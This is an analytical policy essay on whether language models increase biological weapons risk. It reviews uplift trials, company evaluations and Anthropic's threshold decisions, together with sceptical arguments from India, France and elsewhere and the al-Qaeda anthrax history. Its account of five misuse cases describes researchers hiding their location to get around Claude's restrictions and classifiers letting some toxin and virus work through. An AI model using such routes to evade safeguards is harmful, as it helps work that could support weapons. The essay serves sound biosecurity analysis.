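Poor use of the models may explain part of the gap. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a model can sometimes diagnose a problem from a photograph. However, people who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. More practice might still help, but the data don't directly support that.

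More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. The barrier was evidently lower than expected for that task and higher for the others, so both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge can cite the trial.

Neither kind of test reproduces an attack. Participants in the trial were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention, and they never had to combine the steps into one project. Both differences would make the results overstate what a novice could do. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and might try harder than students paid by the hour.

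### Old models and company tests

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR. The results appeared six months after the last session, and by December 2026 most of the models in the trial were more than a year old. People were still citing RAND's null result, which described models from 2023, when Anthropic measured a large gain with much better ones. The laboratory result could become outdated in the same way. No group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, so nobody outside the companies and governments can say whether the result still holds for newer models.

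Companies also run faster tests of their own. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight companies had published. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model that scores low on such a benchmark is unlikely to help much, but a high score does not show that a novice could use the model's answers. By mid-2025, models had reached high scores on most of these benchmarks, so those tests could no longer provide reassurance.

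Outsiders could learn little from the other tests, because companies withheld the grading criteria and often the methods. For example, Anthropic had defined a fivefold gain in its planning trial as a significant additional risk. The internet-only score was 25%, so the threshold was 125%. Anthropic had not published the scale, but if scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme for weapons plans would be dangerous, but Ho and Berg thought this could not account for all the missing details.

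They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result makes a model harder to release. They found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They still largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because they thought the evidence made it hard to rule out that models could enable an amateur to make a weapon, though it did not show that they could.

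### Threshold decisions in 2026

Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to more skilled users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests found the company's 2025 models well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated researcher with dangerous work. For its latest models, the company wrote, "the evidence is no longer certain", so it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions, including many that legitimate scientists ask.

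Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that its more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

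A precautionary decision of this kind is weak evidence of danger, because the company acts when it can no longer prove that a model is safe. That may happen because the model has improved or because the old tests have become too easy. Officials abroad would be reading too much into "Anthropic has crossed its biological threshold" if they took it as a measurement of uplift. The judgement about Mythos 5.2 is somewhat more informative, because the company could have said it could not rule out the higher risk and did not.

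### Five cases at Anthropic and one at Google

Trials measure what people can do with a model, but not whether anyone with bad intentions tries to use one. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of researchers who had hidden their countries while using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It described the cases as the first evidence of this kind from a private company, and withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

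| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, planned for a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How a family of viruses related to smallpox resists the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, partly because the project aimed to weaken a virus |
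| A catalogue of venom toxins, with medical aims | Helped build the catalogue and a system for improving the toxins | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

These cases show very little about the researchers' intent. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it for any purpose, including work on a vaccine. Hiding does not distinguish harmless users from hostile ones if both are equally likely to do it. The request in the last case to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports is more suspicious, though scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work. Anthropic did not say that any of the researchers meant harm.

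Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative noted that Anthropic had tried to judge intent by combining technical signs, such as the kind of pathogen, with social ones, such as the country and the institution. Combining them is sensible when the technical signs are ambiguous, but the same experiment will then look more suspicious in a rival state than in an allied one.

The headline of the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is stronger than the cases support. Anthropic banned accounts, but its classifiers let much of the work through, and the article reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the newspaper it was "an incredibly nuanced situation".

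The cases have no comparison group, so they can't show whether Claude enabled researchers to do work they couldn't have done otherwise. A researcher who drafts a grant application in an hour has saved time, but a working virologist could have written one without Claude. Anthropic estimated that the help in the bird flu case was mainly clerical. It took the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its restrictions, not that an attack with Claude's help was near. The company had also chosen the cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

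Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared in the same month as Anthropic's report. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Google's report described a single case, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. The purpose is much clearer than in Anthropic's cases, although someone might ask for such a guide out of curiosity or to test the safeguards. The request also doesn't show whether the user could have followed the guide.

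The largest trials tested novices because the companies originally feared that a chatbot would turn an amateur into a terrorist. The five cases in Anthropic's report involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, who already had the laboratory skill that the novices lacked. If the danger comes from scientists like these, a null result with undergraduates is not very reassuring.

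Kaelber (2026), a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, goes further in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* and argues that chatbots are not the most important tools for such people. He considers specialised biological AI tools already better than experts at some design tasks, though unable to invent a virus from nothing. For one comparable task, designing proteins that attach to a target, he estimates that about one in a thousand designs worked in 2022 and half worked in 2025. A small team can test a handful of designs but not thousands, so this improvement could matter more to a skilled group than any chatbot's advice, though none of the trials with novices measured its effect.

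### Who has run the trials

Almost all of this evidence comes from American organizations: MIT, RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, Los Alamos, Active Site, and Scale AI and SecureBio, which together produced the study of computer-based tasks. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the laboratory trial, and each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Neither controlled the design, and the main result did not support the warnings AI companies had given.

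Britain is the other country whose government has published results comparing people with and without a language model. It has also paid for trials in other fields. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial on hacking, with 157 people, that the AI Security Institute commissioned.

No government outside the United States and Britain appears to have published an uplift trial in biology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models' answers, not what people could do with them. The EU, which is paying for biological tests, may yet publish a trial. For now, officials in Paris, Tokyo or Delhi who want to judge whether language models add to biological risk have to rely on data from the two countries most worried about it.

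Cost is a poor excuse for that. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which considers a shortage of people able to run such studies a bigger obstacle than money. Four people spent more than a year setting it up. Even Canada's AI safety institute, with a much smaller budget than Britain's, could afford to repeat the trial several times with newer models.

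## Sceptical arguments made in other countries

Researchers in India, France and Canada have questioned the claim that AI makes biological weapons much easier to build. Much of what they wrote in 2024 was consistent with the evidence at the time, and their point about laboratory skill still is. But they wrote for think tanks, companies and universities, and no government appears to have examined the claim and published reasons for rejecting it.

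### An Indian think tank's case

*A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence* (Ramakrishnan, 2024), a brief for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, concluded that AI in its current form was unlikely to lead to biological weapons.

Ramakrishnan's main reason is that someone who has an AI system's detailed plan for making a pathogen still has to do the experiments, which take training, trial and error, and expensive equipment. A novice also cannot tell when a language model's output is fabricated. Ramakrishnan thought AI had made technical information quicker to find, but not easier to turn into a biological agent.

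The 2025 laboratory trial supports this argument for novices, since access to language models did not significantly raise the number who finished. The argument is weaker for trained scientists, who can already do much of the bench work. Ramakrishnan considers an attack by a disgruntled scientist unlikely because the risk of being caught is high. But the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist with laboratory access to anthrax.

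The brief also argues that India's most likely attackers have little reason to use biological weapons. They are ethnic nationalists and separatists who want broad political support or international recognition, and an outbreak could harm the people they claim to represent. This is plausible for separatists but less so for groups based abroad, such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, which attacked Mumbai in 2008 and did not depend on Indian sympathy. Ramakrishnan cites correspondence with an unnamed bioweapons expert for this point, so readers cannot check the reasoning behind it.

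Ramakrishnan thinks states are unlikely to use biological weapons because so many have signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. A contagious disease released in another country could also reach India, regardless of what Indian separatists want. Ramakrishnan's arguments give India a reason to rank the danger below others, but they do not show that language models add nothing to it.

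The brief nevertheless recommends a national biosecurity framework. Ramakrishnan wants compulsory synthesis screening, exercises in which experts play attackers to test AI models, limits on some biological training data, and an AI safety institute whose work includes biosecurity. One reason for the framework is that a foreigner could misuse an open-source biological tool made in India.

Ramakrishnan, an Indian sceptic, describes Indian policy on AI-enabled biological weapons as a "vacuum". This is direct evidence against the idea that informed scepticism explains India's inaction, because even a sceptic did not think the government had considered the question. The government announced a safety institute the following month, but its AI guidelines of November 2025 still covered malicious use only in general terms.

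### Al-Qaeda and American warnings

Ramakrishnan also warns that publicity can attract attackers. According to the brief, American insistence that biological weapons were cheap and easy to make was a crucial factor in al-Qaeda's attempts to build one between 1997 and 2001.

The evidence comes from a computer that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American invasion. *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*, a paper from the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy, quotes a message found on it. In April 1999 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told the group's military chief that they had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to produce. Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen's 1997 television appearance with a bag of sugar. A photograph of Cohen with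 the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

The message is good evidence that American warnings influenced al-Qaeda's choice of weapon, but weaker evidence that they created its ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee on such weapons, several years before Cohen's broadcast. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack of 1995. Harmouch (2026), in The Washington Quarterly, describes the ambition as longstanding and notes that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Bin Laden said this in 1998, the year before al-Zawahiri's message.

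Al-Qaeda's programme went badly. It began in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and the group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed. Rauf failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree in science. The group abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar when American-led forces invaded in October 2001.

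This failure supports Ramakrishnan's point about practical obstacles. A language model could have explained microbiology to al-Zawahiri, but it could not have supplied the strain or the money. But he was also looking for a specialist, and a model might partly meet that need today.

Ramakrishnan wants governments to discourage attackers by stressing how difficult biological weapons are to make. That would work only while they remained difficult to make, and attackers can now try a chatbot whether or not American officials mention the risk. If officials stayed quiet about it, they would also find it harder to persuade legislators and DNA suppliers to take precautions. Even so, al-Zawahiri's message is a good reason not to say that AI has made biological weapons easy to make, especially when the laboratory evidence suggests otherwise.

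### *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*

In the same month as the Indian brief, 13 researchers published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They examined whether the published evidence justified governments' attention to the subject, and concluded that it did not support the popular fears. Three of the researchers worked for the Canadian company Cohere, one for Mistral in Paris and one for Ashoka University in India. Ten of the 13, including two of the Cohere staff, were based in the United States or Britain.

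For language models, the paper reviewed four tests of whether a model could help someone plan an attack. Three were the MIT class exercise and the trials by RAND and OpenAI. In the fourth, Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models, without enough detail for outsiders to judge its significance. According to the heading of the paper's summary table, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the Anthropic entry in the same table does not support so broad a claim. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four tests, so the tests were less independent of one another than they might appear.

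For biological AI tools, the researchers pointed to weaknesses in the best-known example, AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. Its predictions had proved less useful for some drug-design work than structures measured by experiment. Training data were also expensive and often proprietary, so the researchers expected biological tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI. That forecast now looks wrong in at least one area, since Kaelber's estimates show rapid progress in designing proteins that attach to a target.

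The most important gap they found was that no study they knew of connected what people learned from a language model with the later steps of an attack, such as obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. They recommended that researchers study the whole sequence with proper control groups, and that governments concentrate on models built or adapted for biology instead of all general-purpose ones.

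Active Site's laboratory trial has since filled part of this gap, and its result was closer to what the sceptics would have expected than to what the forecasters predicted. The results of the planning tests, however, counted against the sceptics. The final version of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in June 2025, still reported no significant uplift. Anthropic had published its first large gain a month earlier, but the researchers had probably finished the text by then.

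The paper's final version takes some newer evidence into account, citing OpenAI's finding that a system called deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also warns that dismissing the possibility that AI could increase the risk "would be irresponsible", and describes the harm as a future risk rather than an immediate one. The paper therefore does not justify governments ignoring the subject.

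The advice to concentrate on specialised models would suit Cohere and Mistral, which sell general-purpose ones. But nine of the 13 researchers worked for neither company, and some of them have supported precautions despite their doubts about the evidence. Anka Reuel of Stanford University worked on the EU's code of practice, and Sayash Kapoor later signed the 2026 letter on synthesis screening.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

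Both the Indian brief and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* depend heavily on the claim that laboratory skill is hard to acquire. Brent and McKelvey made the main reply in the RAND paper whose final version appeared in December 2025. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

They start from people who succeeded at complicated technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian who made explosives, and from scientists' past efforts to write down how they construct viruses. From these cases they list "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, which a person or a language model can describe in words. If such descriptions are enough, a motivated user with a model needs much less practice than the sceptics suppose.

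The paper's first version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), also criticised existing benchmarks for overlooking how AI could help people who already have skills. It suggested that it might already be too late to introduce better benchmarks. In the final version, Brent and McKelvey thought that better benchmarks might help developers make future models safer, though wider measures could still be necessary.

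The argument about skilled users is difficult for the sceptics to answer, because these users already have more of the knowledge that a chatbot cannot supply. The case against tacit knowledge as a barrier is weaker. The Norwegian's success does not show how many others tried and failed, and most novices in the laboratory trial did not finish the core tasks even with a language model.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, answers this kind of argument with an example from Soviet history. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to Stepnogorsk, the plant received samples and extensive written instructions. It still needed five years to achieve production, even with on-site help from the scientists who had designed the weapon. Staff spent part of that time adapting the process to local equipment and conditions,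 and the result differed from the original.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University in Virginia, accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but other kinds are harder to pass on. A scientist may be unaware of a habit that makes an experiment work, and a team may know things that none of its members knows alone. Secret programmes have particular trouble building up such knowledge because the precautions that hide them also make it harder for members to learn from one another.

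*Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from Second Thoughts, uses one of the most basic tasks in biology, moving liquid from one container to another, to illustrate the problem. The Belfer Center takes a view closer to Brent and McKelvey's, and thinks language models can already substitute for some knowledge that used to require decades of experience.

The two sides partly have different weapons in mind. The Soviet Union needed anthrax in large quantities because it does not normally spread between people. Brent and McKelvey worry about contagious viruses, which could cause great harm without mass production. Stepnogorsk is therefore a better guide to how a state builds an arsenal than to what a small group might attempt. But smallpox is contagious, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that the Soviets had the same difficulty when a second site tried to produce their smallpox weapon.

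The published evidence on complete beginners favours the sceptics so far, but there is much less on trained people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes watching what scientists who use AI in their own experiments can and cannot do with it, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

The dispute matters more for some policies than for others. If skill and materials are the main obstacles, governments should first keep those obstacles in place. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and warns against treating regulation as the automatic response to a new technology. This view also supports synthesis screening, which controls a material rather than information. The case for restricting what language models may answer depends more on Brent and McKelvey being right.

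### France, Germany and Denmark

*Le bioterrorisme, une menace fantasmée ?* ("Bioterrorism, an imaginary threat?"; Gondat, 2026), published in the French-language outlet Le Rubicon, argues that the threat is credible but unlikely, and that people have exaggerated it to some extent since 2000. It briefly mentions that AI could eventually reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

Gondat follows the American anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin in attributing the exaggeration to American politics. According to Guillemin, politicians and scientists spread an apocalyptic picture of biological attack in the 1990s, and a handful of President Clinton's advisers, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the genome researcher Craig Venter, were particularly influential. This supports the idea that the way Americans framed the threat shaped the concern, but the concern could still be justified even if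 its origins were political.

The article's other evidence is that no bioterrorist attack has succeeded since 2001, despite the American commission's 2008 forecast. Gondat leaves out that the forecast was conditional. The lack of attacks is also less reassuring than it seems, because even with a 1.5% chance of a catastrophic attack every year, there would be about a 70% chance of going 24 years without one. Gondat acknowledges that prevention may also have helped.

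French officials who write about biological risk tend to emphasise dangers other than AI. Braun (2025), who works in the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, reviewed the field in *Revue des enjeux de sûreté, de sécurité et de dualité*. Braun writes in the abstract that AI is driving the growth of biological research, but the analysis of risks covers laboratory accidents, the theft and hostile use of pathogens, and the misuse of published research. AI would fit easily under the last of these, so Braun seems to have given it a lower priority rather than dismissed it.

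France already strictly controls physical access to pathogens. Anyone who handles the most dangerous agents needs individual authorisation, and inspectors check the laboratories. Braun concludes from past attacks that laboratories must protect their stocks from theft. Officials who think mainly about theft have less reason to examine what chatbots can explain.

*La recherche scientifique face aux recherches duales à risque* (Binder, 2025) gives a history of France's national advisory council for biosecurity, to which Binder belongs. The council, which the government created in 2015, has studied gene editing, research with potential for misuse, and laboratory accidents. In 2019 it recommended negotiations to control transfers of gene sequences between laboratories and from the companies that make the sequences. French specialists thus proposed something close to synthesis screening three years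 before ChatGPT was released, and their proposal did not depend on an argument about language models.

The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) published a study of AI and biological weapons in 2026, and members of parliament attended a public hearing on it on 8 July, according to TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026). A summary of the study, TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, says that nobody can reliably assess how the danger might change and calls for continuous monitoring, a position that is neither alarmist nor dismissive.

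Denmark also returned to the subject in summer 2026, when its Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, part of a state health institute, published the first update since 2020 to the national assessment of man-made biological threats. Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, praises the document for taking a broader view of AI than people who work on AI safety usually do. The German and Danish studies came about three years after the first American and British policies, which suggests that Germany and Denmark were late to pay attention to the risk rather than firmly sceptical of it.

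### Rejection, other priorities and silence

Commentators may call a government sceptical of AI-enabled biological risk just because it has done little about it. A government makes a reasoned sceptical argument only if it describes the claimed risk, examines the evidence and explains why the evidence falls short. A government with other priorities may accept that the risk exists and still spend its money on natural outbreaks or economic growth. If a government says nothing, its officials may not have considered the question, may have private doubts or may be working on it in secret.

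| Country | Text | Position |
|---|---|---|
| France | Security official's review, 2025 | Other priorities, although EU law binds France to address the risk |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | General wording, close to silence on biology |
| Germany | Parliamentary study, 2026 | Examined the question and called for monitoring |
| Denmark | National threat assessment, 2026 | Examined the question |
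| China | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Names the risk |
| Japan | G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Names the risk, in a joint text |

None of these governments is known to have published a reasoned rejection of the concern. This finding rests mainly on documents in English and French, so a ministry paper in Chinese, Japanese or Portuguese could overturn it. The national strategies that NTI counted in the Global South count as silence on the risk, not rejection of it.

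Putting natural outbreaks first is defensible. Covid-19 killed millions of people, whereas terrorists are known to have killed only a handful with biological weapons. Spending on disease surveillance and hospitals would also help after a deliberate release. But the two problems differ. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes the RAND scientist Junaid Nabi's complaint that American policy confuses preparing for natural pandemics with defending against engineered agents. If Nabi is right, a country ready for the next coronavirus could still be badly prepared for an attack.

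### American and British sceptics

Many of the leading sceptics, including Vogel, Lentzos and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, work in the countries where concern is greatest. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, accused scientists and technology experts of an "about-face". It contrasted their 2023 warnings with their statements a year later, and told policymakers to take this as a lesson against regulating too early. The large gains in later planning tests make ITIF's verdict look premature.

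Sceptics elsewhere have borrowed heavily from Americans. Ramakrishnan relied on RAND's trial and thanked Gregory Koblentz, of George Mason University, for comments on a draft. Gondat cited Vogel, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Guillemin. An Argentine defence university carries *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales*, a Spanish version of an article from the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Ramakrishnan also cites. These writers may well be right, but their work does not independently confirm the American sceptics' case.

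Opinion also varies within countries. Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, helped write one of the best-known sceptical papers. But in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, a commentary for a Canadian think tank, Hiebert treats the danger as serious and worries that rivalry between great powers is distracting governments from it.

An American public body has come closer to officially rejecting the concern than any foreign government in the table. In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not at that time significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon. It reasoned that they offered no information beyond what was already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes this in support of its own conclusion. The commission limited its judgement to the models of the day, and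 the US government kept its biological risk policies anyway.
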